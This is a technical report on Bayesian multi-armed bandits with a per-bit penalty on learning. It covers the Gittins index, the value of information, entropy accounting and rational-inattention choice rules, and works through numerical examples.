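# Information penalties in Bayesian bandit problems: how a cost on learning changes the best policy

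## Bayesian bandits and the measurement of information

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose payoffs it does not fully know. Pulling an arm gives a random payoff, and the agent sees only the payoff of the arm it pulled. In the Bayesian version, the agent starts with probabilities over what the arms are like (the prior) and revises them after every pull (the posterior). Each pull therefore gives the agent both a payoff and information about the arms. An information penalty reduces the agent's payoff for each unit of information it takes in, or for each unit by which its beliefs or behaviour move from a starting point.

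Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who objected to the cruelty of running medical trials blindly, without moving patients towards the drug that seemed to be working. The name came two decades later from a two-lever machine used by Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how mice and then people learn. "One-armed bandit" was already slang for a slot machine. Their subjects faced a dilemma between what are now called exploration (choosing an arm for the information it gives) and exploitation (choosing an arm for its expected immediate reward).

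### The belief as the state of the problem

Suppose an arm yields a reward of 1 (a success) or 0 (a failure). A good arm succeeds with probability 0.8 and a bad arm with probability 0.2, and the agent's prior gives each case a probability of 0.5. To update by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each case by the probability of the observed result in that case, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. After a success, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability that the arm is good rises to 0.8. A failure would instead lower it to 0.2. One success and one failure, in either order, return it to 0.5.

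The agent doesn't need to remember the order of its results, because its current belief contains all the past information relevant to the future. Bandit theorists treat this belief as the state of a dynamic programme, a problem solved by calculating the value of each state. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) sets up the same structure for an arm whose success rate could be anywhere between 0 and 1. With a Beta prior, the usual choice, two numbers, a and b, describe the belief. The expected payoff is a/(a + b), and each pull adds 1 to a after a success or 1 to b after a failure.

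A payoff t periods away has weight δ^t, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, so later payoffs count for less. At δ = 0.9 the weights add up to 10, which makes the problem roughly like one with ten undiscounted pulls.

Write r(b, a) for the expected payoff of arm a at belief b, and b′ for the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the agent pulls a and sees payoff y. The value V(b) of a belief then satisfies the Bellman equation:

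V(b) = max over a of { r(b, a) + δ Σ_y P(y | b, a) V(b′) }

In words, the agent picks the arm with the highest sum of expected immediate reward and the discounted value of continuing optimally from the updated belief. All exploration comes from the second term. The equation is hard to solve because there are so many states. Lattimore and Szepesvári count about 10^11 for a problem with only five arms and fifty pulls.

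### Why the worse-looking arm can be the right one

Suppose an agent has two pulls, with δ = 0.9, and can choose between the uncertain arm and a safe arm that always pays 0.55. The uncertain arm looks worse because its expected payoff is 0.5. If the agent starts with the safe arm, it learns nothing and stays with that arm, for a total of 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 1.045.

If the agent instead tries the uncertain arm first, a success raises that arm's expected payoff to 0.68, and the agent pulls it again. A failure lowers it to 0.32, and the agent switches to the safe arm. The two results are equally likely, so the second pull is worth (0.68 + 0.55)/2 = 0.615 on average, and the total is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.615 = 1.0535. The agent gives up 0.05 in the first period for an expected gain of 0.065 in the second, which is worthwhile only if δ is above about 0.77. The uncertain arm's expected payoff, averaged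 over the two results, is still 0.5, so the gain comes entirely from being able to choose the second arm based on the first result.

Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, solved a problem of this kind numerically over an infinite horizon. One arm wins with probability 0.7 if it is the better of the two and 0.3 if it is not; the other wins with probability 0.55 or 0.45. For a range of beliefs, the optimal policy pulls the first arm even though the second has the higher expected payoff, and this range widens as δ rises. They also treat the case in which both arms are equally informative, where the agent has no reason to give up expected immediate payoff to learn more.

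### The Gittins index

For one important class of bandits there is a far shorter route to the optimal policy. Consider a single arm, and suppose that the agent's only alternative is a sure payoff of g per pull, for ever. If g is low the agent tries the arm, and if g is high it takes the sure payoff. The Gittins index of the arm is the g at which the agent is indifferent. An equivalent formula is

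G = max over τ of E[Σ_{t<τ} δ^t r_t] / E[Σ_{t<τ} δ^t],

where r_t is the payoff of the arm's pull at time t and τ is any rule for when to stop, provided the agent pulls at least once. The top line is discounted payoff up to stopping and the bottom line is discounted time. John Gittins proved in the 1970s that an agent who always pulls the arm with the highest index gets the highest possible expected discounted payoff. Since each index depends on one arm alone, a problem with a hundred arms falls apart into a hundred small ones.

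Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives a table of indices at δ = 0.9 that puts numbers on the worth of exploring. An untested drug whose success rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 1 has an expected success rate of 0.5 and an index of 0.7029. An agent should therefore prefer it to a drug known to work 70% of the time. Weber also compares a drug at a = 2, b = 3 with one at a = 6, b = 7. The first has the lower expected success rate, 2/5 against 6/13, but a very slightly higher index, 0.5163 against 0.5156, so it should go to the next patient. (Weber's slide prints the two rates as 3/7 and 7/15, which does not fit the table's own counting; the ordering is the same either way.)

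The proof in Weber and in Lattimore and Szepesvári uses an imaginary fee that a gambler pays for each pull of an arm. The fee starts at the highest level that still makes playing worthwhile, which is the arm's index. When bad results push the index below the fee, the fee is lowered to the new index so that the gambler stays willing to play. Each arm's fee therefore never rises. No policy's expected earnings exceed its expected fees, and the two are equal when the gambler always plays the arm with the highest index. The maximum expected earnings therefore equal the maximum expected fees. Because discounting shrinks later fees, the gambler pays the most by taking the highest fees first.

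This argument depends on several conditions, and the theorem usually fails without them. The arms must be independent, or a pull of one would change the fees on another. The pair that Hirling and colleagues study does not qualify, since a single hidden fact determines how good both arms are. Wang's *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) has since weakened this requirement to a form of conditional independence. According to *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015), the theorem also needs an infinite horizon, a constant discount factor and one arm at a time, and it does not extend to bandits with a penalty for switching arms. Even when the theorem fails, the index strategy can be close to optimal. Lattimore's *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a finite-horizon example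 in which the index strategy moves to the second arm once a parameter of that arm passes about 0.082, while the optimal policy waits until 0.116. Yet in simulations with two arms and short horizons, the two strategies behaved almost identically.

Index methods can also handle an explicit cost of looking. Scully and Terenin use the economist Martin Weitzman's problem of Pandora's boxes, in which the agent pays to open boxes and finally keeps the contents of one. Suppose an open box holds 10. Opening box 1 costs 1 and reveals 14 or 0 with equal chances. Opening box 2 also costs 1 and reveals 18 with probability one fifth, otherwise 0. An agent who looks one step ahead opens box 1 first, because its expected improvement after the fee is 1, against 0.6 for box 2. The indices are 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so the optimal agent opens box 2 first and averages 11.4 after fees, against 11.3 for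 the one-step agent. The fee is the same however much the box reveals, whereas an information penalty rises with what the agent learns.

Where no index applies, people use simpler rules. Thompson sampling, the oldest, chooses each arm with probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best. The agent samples one set of values for the arms' unknown parameters from its posterior, then pulls the arm that would be best if those values were true.

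Theorists commonly judge such rules by their regret, the expected payoff lost relative to a stated benchmark, which is usually a policy that always pulls the best arm. Even the Bayes-optimal policy has regret, because it must use some pulls to learn which arm is best.

### Free information does not hurt

In the two-pull example, the agent gave up some payoff to get information. If the same observation had been free, accepting it could not have lowered the agent's expected payoff. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in general in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

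The proof uses the fact that an average of maxima is never less than the maximum of the averages. An agent who observes first can choose the best act for each possible result, while an agent who does not observe must choose one act for all of them. The informed agent therefore does at least as well in expectation, and strictly better unless a single act is best whatever the result. With the safe arm at 0.55, seeing one free result from the uncertain arm raises the expected payoff of the next pull from 0.55 to 0.615. With the safe arm at 0.7, seeing the result does not raise the expected payoff, because even a success would leave the uncertain arm at 0.68.

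In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the theorem's assumptions. Observing must not change the situation, which rules out testing whether a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be sure that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Finally, the theorem assumes standard expected-utility theory. It fails in evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what the act is evidence for, so that merely agreeing to look can be bad news.

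David Blackwell extended the comparison from "some information or none" to any two experiments. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one experiment as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it makes attainable every pattern of expected losses that the other does. This holds whenever the second experiment can be reproduced by adding noise to the first. The 1951 paper proved the converse for two possible states of the world, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes. Many pairs of experiments remain unranked because each can be better for some decision.

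A standard Bayesian avoids learning only when it requires giving something up. If an agent turns down a relevant observation it could have without giving anything up, the model must include a penalty on the information itself.

### Entropy, divergence and information gain

To charge for information by the unit one needs a unit that ranks every experiment. The usual choice comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy of a belief b over possible states s is

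H(b) = −Σ_s b(s) log₂ b(s),

measured in bits, or in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 bit when two states are equally likely. The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q,

D(p‖q) = Σ_s p(s) log₂ [p(s)/q(s)],

measures how far p is from q. It is never negative, it is zero only when the two are equal, and it generally changes if p and q trade places, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

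The information gain from a pull is the expected reduction in the entropy of the agent's belief about the arm's state. It equals the expected KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, and is also called the mutual information between the payoff and the arm's state. For the arm that succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.2, the prior has an entropy of 1 bit. Either result leaves the agent 80% sure of one state, which reduces the entropy to 0.722 bits. The pull therefore yields 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

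The next pull yields less information on average. After a success, a second success would cut the entropy from 0.722 to 0.323 bits, but a failure would raise it to 1 bit. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32, so the expected reduction is 0.182 bits. A single observation can therefore leave the agent more uncertain, but no observation increases its uncertainty in expectation. The expected information from any number of pulls cannot exceed 1 bit, the initial entropy. The same calculation explains the band of beliefs that Hirling and colleagues found. From an even prior, their first arm yields 0.119 bits per pull and their second yields 0.007, about a sixteenth as much.

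Information gain is consistent with Blackwell's ranking, in that a more informative experiment never yields fewer bits. But the number of bits does not depend on how much the agent can gain by using the information. The first pull of the uncertain arm yields 0.278 bits whether the safe arm pays 0.55 or 0.7. The result is worth 0.065 on the next pull in the first case and nothing on that pull in the second, but a charge per bit is the same in both.

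With an information penalty the agent maximises expected payoff minus λ times some such quantity, where λ, the price of information, is the payoff given up per unit. (Information-directed sampling, the method that Hirling and colleagues study, counts information in an arm's favour instead.) Theories differ over what λ should multiply:

- information about the arms, meaning the bits that payoffs carry about which arms are good;
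- departure from a default policy, meaning how far the agent's action probabilities move from those it falls back on when it processes no information about the case at hand;
- revision of beliefs, meaning how far the agent's probabilities end up from where they began;
- the size of the learning target, meaning the bits needed to pin down whatever the agent sets out to learn, which may be less than the identity of the best arm;
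- use of future information, meaning how heavily today's choice leans on what later observations will reveal.

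## One uncertain arm with a price on each bit

An agent chooses between a known arm that gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull and the uncertain arm from the previous section, which succeeds with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The agent believes the uncertain arm is good with probability p, has two pulls, and does not discount future rewards. The arithmetic for this example, here and below, is original to this report.

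The uncertain arm's expected payoff is 0.2 + 0.6p, which reaches 0.5 at p = 0.5. An agent with a single pull would therefore switch arms at exactly that belief. With two pulls it should switch earlier. Suppose p lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and the agent tries the uncertain arm. As in the earlier two-pull example, it repeats the arm after a success and goes to the known arm after a failure. The expected total has three parts:

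- 0.2 + 0.6p from the first pull;
- 0.04 + 0.6p from the second pull when the first succeeds (the probability of two successes in a row);
- 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6p) from the known arm when the first pull fails.

These add up to 0.64 + 0.9p. Two pulls of the known arm give 1, so the uncertain arm is worth trying whenever p is above 0.40. At p = 0.40, the uncertain arm's expected payoff is 0.44, so an agent that tries it gives up 0.06 on the first pull to learn more about the arm.

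### When the agent can leave the outcome unread

Now suppose the agent incurs a penalty of λ for each bit it learns. The effect depends heavily on whether the agent can collect the payoff without observing it. An investor can leave a brokerage statement unopened, but a gambler at a slot machine can hardly avoid seeing the payout.

Suppose first that looking is optional. The number of bits in a look at belief p is

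I(p) = h(0.2 + 0.6p) − 0.722,

where h is the entropy of an event with the given probability and 0.722 is the entropy that the outcome would still have if the agent knew the arm's type. At p = 0.5 this gives the 0.278 bits of the previous section. The agent never looks at the second outcome, since it has no further choice to make. Trying the uncertain arm and looking is therefore worth 0.64 + 0.9p − λI(p). At a price of 0.1 per bit, this exceeds 1 only when p is above about 0.43. A look at that belief yields 0.273 bits and costs about 0.027.

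A look helps most at p = 0.5, where it raises the expected total from 1 to 1.09. It yields 0.278 bits there, so the gain is about 0.32 per bit. If the price per bit is any higher, the agent never looks, and its threshold returns to 0.5, the same as if it could not learn.

The penalty also changes what a confident agent does. Without it, looking at the first outcome is useful up to p = 0.8, because below that level a failure would make the agent switch to the known arm. With a penalty of 0.1 per bit, the agent stops looking at about p = 0.725, and above that it pulls the uncertain arm twice.

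Two machine learning papers study this kind of optional looking with a fee per look instead of a price per bit. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the learner collects every reward but must pay a fixed query cost to see it, and that cost counts toward its regret. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) scores the number of queries and the regret separately. In the example, a fee of 0.0278 per look costs the same as 0.1 per bit at p = 0.5, but the agent would stop looking when p is about 0.707 instead of 0.725, because the fee does not shrink as the agent becomes more certain.

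Cohen and Solan (2009), in *Bandit problems with Lévy payoff processes*, separate receiving from seeing more generally. Their risky arm produces one stream that the agent both receives and sees, one that it only sees, and one that it only receives. The streams the agent sees determine how fast it learns, and those it receives determine what the arm is worth.

### When learning comes with every pull

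If the agent cannot avoid seeing the outcome, the information penalty applies to every pull of the uncertain arm, including the last, when the information is no longer useful. At 0.1 per bit, the last pull is worth 0.2 + 0.6p − 0.1I(p), which reaches 0.5 only at p ≈ 0.546. For p between 0.5 and 0.546, the agent rejects the uncertain arm to avoid the penalty, even though that arm has the higher expected payoff.

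This can happen in the middle of a problem too. Suppose the agent starts 82% sure that the arm is good, and the first pull fails. Its belief falls to about 0.53 and the arm's expected payoff to 0.52, which is still better than the known arm. But the charge for another pull is about 0.028, which reduces the arm's value to 0.492, so the agent drops it.

On the first pull, the agent has to count both the penalty it incurs now and the one it will incur if it succeeds and pulls again. This moves the first threshold to about 0.44.

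| | No price | 0.1 per bit, looking optional | 0.1 per bit, looking unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest p for trying the uncertain arm first | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Lowest p for pulling it last | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Price at which the first threshold reaches 0.50 | – | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The thresholds for the first pull are close together, so being able to look away makes little difference to an agent that wants to explore. It matters much more when the information has no use. The penalty may lead an agent that can look away to learn less, but only an agent that can't look away sometimes turns down the arm with the higher expected payoff.

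### The total bill

Over many pulls these charges add up in a simple way. Write H_t for the entropy of the agent's belief before pull t, counting from 0. The charge for that pull is λ times the expected fall from H_t to H_{t+1}. If the agent does not discount, the intermediate entropies cancel when the charges are summed, and after T pulls

expected total charge = λ (H_0 − E[H_T]).

The expected penalty depends only on the agent's uncertainty at the start and its expected uncertainty at the end. At p = 0.5, the agent starts with 1 bit of entropy. If it always pulls the uncertain arm twice, it is penalized for 0.278 bits and then 0.182, or 0.460 in total, and its expected final entropy is 0.540 bits. If it stops after a failure, it is penalized for 0.369 bits on average, and its expected final entropy is 0.631 bits.

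Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, use the same identity with the sign reversed, for agents that receive a reward per bit. *Time preference and information acquisition* (2018) applies it to an agent that starts at even odds and learns at a fixed rate until it is certain. The units are such that full certainty costs 1 and the agent spends 1 per unit of time. The agent might do all its learning before it decides, wait for one decisive signal that arrives at a random moment, or watch a noisy signal that drifts towards the truth. The expected learning time is 1 in every case, because the expected total cost is 1. Only the spread of possible finishing times differs. (Some other measures of how far a belief moves do not cancel like this, and with them the route matters.)

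The identity also limits the expected total penalty. In the example, the agent starts with at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so at 0.1 per bit the limit is 0.1, even over a thousand pulls. A good arm yields 0.3 more than the known arm on every pull, so the longer the problem, the less the penalty should change the agent's early choices.

### Why discounting rewards delay

With discounting the cancellation is incomplete, because the agent weights each charge by the date on which it falls due. Over an infinite horizon, collecting the terms for each entropy gives

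E[Σ_t δ^t λ(H_t − H_{t+1})] = λH_0 − λ(1−δ) E[Σ_t δ^t H_{t+1}].

The term λH_0 is the same for every policy, so an agent that pays for information ranks policies exactly as if learning were free and it received λ(1−δ) per period for each bit of uncertainty it still had. It is as if the agent paid for all its uncertainty at the start and then collected interest on the part it had not yet removed. *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) uses the same accounting for a fee on leaving an arm, with the agent paying the fee on arrival and receiving (1−δ) times the fee in every period that it stays.

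Discounting gives the agent a reason to postpone learning, because a later penalty counts for less. Suppose the agent must pull both arms of the example once, in either order, and has no later decision to make. At p = 0.5 both arms have the same expected payoff, so without discounting the order makes no difference. With δ = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1 per bit, pulling the known arm first saves (1 − 0.9) × 0.1 × 0.278, or about 0.003.

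Discounting can determine whether an agent has a reason to seek information early, as an example from Viteri and colleagues shows. A machine's alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either ask whether it will ever ring or just listen. With the paper's prior, the expected information in the long run totals two bits under every policy, so an undiscounted reward per bit gives no reason to ask. A discounted reward does, because asking brings some of the information forward. If each bit carries a penalty instead, the undiscounted total is still the same under every policy, but a discounting agent now incurs a smaller penalty by not asking.

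The interest on uncertainty does not make an agent spread its learning out. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025) studies an agent that buys information separately from its actions and does not see its payoffs. Each purchase costs a fixed fee plus the expected increase in certainty, which can be measured, for example, by the fall in entropy. With such costs, the agent has no reason to buy in instalments, and if the state of the world never changes, it buys at most once. Waiting changes neither its belief nor its choices, so if waiting is better today, it will also be better tomorrow. A bandit agent cannot buy everything at once because it learns only as fast as it pulls, but it faces the same stationary choice whenever it considers the known arm.

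### A Gittins index that includes the charge

The Gittins theorem survives an unavoidable charge per bit when the arms are independent. The entropy of a belief about several independent arms is the sum of their separate entropies, and a pull changes only one term of that sum. The charge for a pull therefore depends on the agent's belief about that arm and on nothing else. The agent can subtract it from the payoff and treat the difference as the arm's reward:

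G_λ = max over τ of E[Σ_{t<τ} δ^t (r_t − λI_t)] / E[Σ_{t<τ} δ^t],

where I_t is the expected information from the arm's pull at time t. The difference r_t − λI_t may be negative, but the version of the theorem in Scully and Terenin allows negative rewards. The agent still pulls the arm with the highest index.

In the example, with δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the uncertain arm's index is 0.704 without a penalty and 0.694 with a penalty of 0.1 per bit. The drop is small because the agent expects to learn less than half a bit before it would give up the arm, and it spreads the penalty for that information over all its pulls up to that point.

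The theorem no longer applies if the agent has several uncertain arms and may leave outcomes unread. Scully and Terenin explain why with Pandora's boxes that the agent may take unopened. In their example, a box holds 14 or 0 with equal probability and costs 1 to open. If the best alternative is worth less than 2, the agent should take the box without opening it. If the alternative is worth between 2 and 12, it should open the box first, and above 12 it should leave the box alone. The best choice for a box therefore depends on the alternative and can't be determined by any number calculated from the box alone. The same is true of looking at a payoff. A look at the uncertain arm is useful when the alternative pays 0.5 but useless when it pays 0.1, because then the agent would stay with the uncertain arm after either result. The Pandora's box problem with optional opening is NP-hard, so a fast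 general method for solving it is unlikely to exist.

The theorem also fails when the charge for pulling one arm depends on the other arms. Suppose the agent pays only for information about which arm is best. If the other arm is known to pay 0.5, a pull of the uncertain arm at p = 0.5 yields 0.278 bits of this information. If the other arm is known to pay 0.9, the same pull yields none, because the agent already knows which arm is best. The charge for the pull therefore changes even though the uncertain arm and the agent's belief about it stay the same. Correlated arms also break the theorem, because pulling one changes the agent's belief about another and so changes the charge for the next pull of that other arm. The theorem also fails if the charge rises more than proportionally with the total number of bits, because bits from one arm then make bits from all the others more expensive.

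Banks and Sundaram proved that even a fixed cost of switching arms couples them enough that no index is always optimal, including one that depends on whether the agent is already using the arm. The cost of returning to the current arm is a reason to stay only if the agent might later return, so the index must include that cost only in that case. Whether the agent might return depends on the other arm, which an arm's index can't take into account.

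### The uncertain coin against the fair coin

With δ below 1 and no last pull, the example becomes the one-fair-coin bandit of Hirling and colleagues. The fair coin wins half the time and so gives no information about anything. The other coin wins with probability θ if it is good and 1 − θ if it is bad. Their formula for the belief at which the agent should switch comes from a solution they call approximate. At θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 it puts the threshold at 0.095, and the exact answer is 0.160. (The paper also prints the fair coin's value as (1−δ)/2, where it should be 1/(2(1−δ)), the value of receiving one half for ever.)

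The exact threshold follows from one observation. A win multiplies the odds that the coin is good by θ/(1−θ), and a loss divides them by the same number, so only the difference between wins and losses matters. At the threshold, the agent is indifferent between the fair coin and tossing the uncertain coin until losses first outnumber wins by one. Let A be the expected discount factor at that moment if the coin is good. Either the first toss loses, or it wins and the count has to fall by two steps:

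A = δ[(1−θ) + θA²], so A = [1 − √(1 − 4δ²θ(1−θ))] / (2δθ).

If the coin is bad the corresponding factor is B = Aθ/(1−θ). Per toss, a good coin gains as much over the fair coin as a bad one loses, so the agent breaks even when p(1−A) = (1−p)(1−B). The threshold is therefore

p* = (1−B) / (2 − A − B).

For θ = 0.8 this gives:

| Discount factor δ | Exact threshold | Approximate formula |
|---|---|---|
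| 0.5 | 0.394 | 0.279 |
| 0.9 | 0.160 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.021 | 0.012 |

An agent that looked only at the next toss would switch away from the uncertain coin once its chance of winning fell below 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the optimal agent still tosses that coin when the chance is about 0.30.

The approximate formula has the same form as an exact result from Cohen and Solan, who solve the case in which payoffs arrive continuously and the risky arm is of a high or a low type. When the high type is as far above the safe payoff as the low type is below it, their threshold is α/(2α + 1), where α rises with impatience and falls as the payoffs become more informative. In their problem, the agent can leave at the moment its belief reaches the threshold. With a coin of θ = 0.8, each loss cuts the odds to a quarter of their previous value, so the agent cannot time its exit as precisely. The option to leave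 is therefore worth less, and the agent needs a higher belief to continue.

An unavoidable price per bit raises the exact threshold further. The agent breaks even when its expected gain from tossing until losses lead by one equals λ times the discounted number of bits it expects to buy. That number has no simple formula but is easy to compute. With θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, a price of 0.1 per bit moves the threshold from 0.160 to 0.172, and a price of 0.35 moves it to 0.208. The threshold reaches 0.5 at a price of about 2 per bit. This is eight times the price that ended exploration when there were only two pulls, because the agent buys each bit once but can use it on every later toss.

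### Giving up a good arm permanently

Once the agent moves to the fair coin, it never goes back, because its belief about the other coin stops changing and its reason for moving still holds. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) states the general rule that, with one uncertain and one known arm, the known arm stays optimal once it becomes optimal, under a wide class of discounting schemes. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2009), in *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, extend the point to any number of arms, correlated or not. If no two arms have the same expected payoff, an agent that plays optimally pulls all but one only finitely often. An agent that pulled two arms forever would learn which was better and have no reason to keep pulling the worse one.

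They also limit how much expected payoff an optimal agent gives up to explore. The undiscounted total it gives up by not pulling the arm that currently looks best is at most δ/(1−δ) times the gap between the expected payoffs of an agent that always knew the best arm and one that always picked the worst. In the coin example with even starting odds and δ = 0.9, the limit is 2.7, but the actual total is about 0.14. Rosenberg and colleagues construct other problems in which the agent comes arbitrarily close to the limit.

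Even an optimal agent that learns for free can therefore abandon the better arm permanently. In the coin example, an agent that starts at p = 0.5 has a belief of 0.2 when losses lead wins by one. This is above the threshold of 0.160, so the agent continues. When losses lead by two, its belief falls to 0.059 and it leaves. If the coin is good, the probability that losses ever lead by two is (0.2/0.8)², or 1 in 16.

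A price of 0.1 per bit doesn't change the agent's behavior, because its belief after one net loss, 0.2, is still above the new threshold of 0.172. At about 0.30 per bit, the threshold passes 0.2 and the agent abandons the coin after a single net loss. This raises the probability of abandoning a good coin from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4, but the agent also drops a bad coin sooner, after 1.7 tosses on average instead of 3.3.

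The effect is hard to tell apart from pessimism. With a penalty of 0.35 per bit, an agent that starts at even odds makes the same choices as an agent that has no penalty on learning but starts 42% sure that the coin is good. Someone who saw only the choices could not tell whether the agent was penalized for learning or had a lower opinion of the coin. Cohen and Solan's comparison of wrong priors gives some idea of the harm. They find that an agent who overrates the risky arm generally earns more than one who underrates it, except when both are patient and the pessimist still thinks the arm is probably good.

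None of this happens in the equally informative case of Hirling and colleagues, where one coin wins with probability θ, the other wins with probability 1 − θ, and the agent does not know which is which. An unavoidable charge is the same for both coins, so it cannot affect the choice. Leaving a coin isn't permanent either, because the agent keeps learning about it from the other one. As δ approaches 1, the regret of the optimal policy from even odds levels off at 1/(2(2θ−1)), or 0.83 when θ = 0.8. With one fair coin, the regret grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/(1−δ).

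An agent that stops learning may also start again if the arms change. In Barilla's model, the state of the world switches back and forth at random, so an agent that stops learning gradually becomes less sure of what it knew and may find information worth buying again. In the long run, it either buys information at regular intervals or stops altogether, and which of these happens can depend on its initial belief. In some problems, an agent with a vague initial belief never buys any information, while a better-informed agent with the same costs and payoffs keeps buying it forever.

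## Charging for what is learned about the world

In the examples so far, the agent could learn about an arm only by pulling it. Often the facts are already available in a timetable, a set of accounts or a page of reviews, but the agent lacks the time and energy to absorb them. Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims began to develop in the late 1990s, gives this idea a mathematical form. The agent chooses what to learn as well as what to do, and it incurs a penalty proportional to the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs.

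Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, wanted to explain why people react slowly and somewhat randomly to prices and incomes that they could look up for free. Economists had usually explained the slowness by adding adjustment costs to their models. Sims argued that a single limit on how many bits a person can process would explain both the slowness and the randomness with fewer parameters. Most later work replaces the limit with a price λ per unit of information. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, point out that the two versions lead to the same behaviour in a single choice problem, because a binding limit has an implicit price. But when the stakes rise, an agent facing a price processes more information, whereas an agent with a fixed limit can do so only by taking attention away from something else.

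The theory also assumes that the agent can get information in any form it likes. For example, an employer might learn only whether an applicant is above some standard, not by how much. The agent still makes mistakes, but it chooses how often to make each kind, which makes it more rational than is usual in theories of bounded rationality.

### The rule for a single choice

Suppose state s has prior probability μ(s) and action a gives utility u(a, s). The agent picks a source of signals, sees a signal and acts. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that the best plan has only one signal for each action. If two signals led to the same action, the agent would incur a penalty for telling them apart and gain nothing from it. Each signal can therefore be treated as a recommended action, and the agent's plan can be described by P(a|s), the probability of taking each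 action in each state.

Write q(a) for the overall probability of action a, averaged over the states. The information that the agent buys is the mutual information between state and action, so it maximises

Σ_s μ(s) Σ_a P(a|s) { u(a, s) − λ ln [P(a|s)/q(a)] }.

For any given P, the average q is also the distribution that makes this expression largest. A small change in q therefore has no first-order effect, and the agent can treat q as fixed while it adjusts P. In each state it moves probability between actions until the term in braces is the same for every action it uses. Solving for P gives

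P(a|s) = q(a) e^{u(a,s)/λ} / Σ_b q(b) e^{u(b,s)/λ}.

If every q(a) is equal, this is the logit rule, which economists commonly use to describe choices that look partly random. Otherwise, it is a logit rule tilted towards the actions the agent was likely to take before learning anything. The agent picks the best action in every state as λ falls towards 0, and relies more on its prior as λ rises.

The agent still has to choose q. Substituting the rule into the objective leaves

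λ Σ_s μ(s) ln Σ_a q(a) e^{u(a,s)/λ},

which the agent maximises over q. At the optimum, the average over states of e^{u(a,s)/λ} / Σ_b q(b) e^{u(b,s)/λ} is exactly 1 for every action that the agent ever takes, and at most 1 for the rest. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, proved these results again with tools from optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost, and extended them from finite lists of actions to continuous ones.

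The simplest case has two equally likely states and a payoff of 1 for an action that matches the state. By symmetry q is one half, and the agent matches the state with probability e^{1/λ}/(1 + e^{1/λ}), where λ is the charge per nat, the usual unit in this literature. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so a charge of 1 per nat is 0.69 per bit. The probability of a match is 0.731 at λ = 1 and 0.881 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1 the agent learns 0.111 nats, and its expected payoff after the charge is 0.620, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

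Now suppose the agent starts out 60% sure of the first state. Its accuracy is still 0.731, but it learns less, 0.091 nats. It takes the first action 72% of the time, and whichever action it takes, it is 73.1% sure that the action is right. It is now right more often in the first state (87% of the time) than in the second (52%). An agent that starts out 73.1% sure or more learns nothing and always takes the likelier action.

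Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt apply the same reasoning to an employer who knows an applicant's group and incurs a penalty for learning more about the applicant. If the employer's expectation for the group is far enough above or below the standard for hiring, the employer accepts or rejects the applicant without learning more. A difference in expectations between groups therefore leads to a larger difference in hiring.

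The tilt also removes a well-known oddity of the ordinary logit rule. Suppose a traveller takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Under the ordinary rule, the traveller then takes each of the three a third of the time, so adding a duplicate bus reduces train use. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive traveller who knows that the buses are equivalent ignores the duplicate and still takes the train half the time. They also show that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, because the new option may give the agent a reason to learn something that favours the old one.

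### Many choices over time

*Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) extends the theory to an agent that acts repeatedly while the state may change. In each period, the agent chooses any signal about the current and past states and is charged λ times the expected fall in entropy. After acting, it sees a free signal, such as the payoff it has just received, that may depend on the action. The agent maximises its expected discounted payoffs minus the charges.

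Steiner and colleagues prove that the agent never needs a complicated plan in which it acquires information now for use much later. Because entropy charges add up and discounting favours delay, as in the previous section, the agent loses nothing by waiting to acquire each piece of information until it acts on it. It can then use one signal per action, as in the single choice, and its past actions record all the information it has been charged for. The argument requires a charge that is linear in entropy. If the charge rose more steeply as the agent acquired more information within a period, the agent might acquire some of it early. According to *Costly Attention and Retirement* (2019), the entropy charge was for some time the only one for which economists could solve such dynamic problems.

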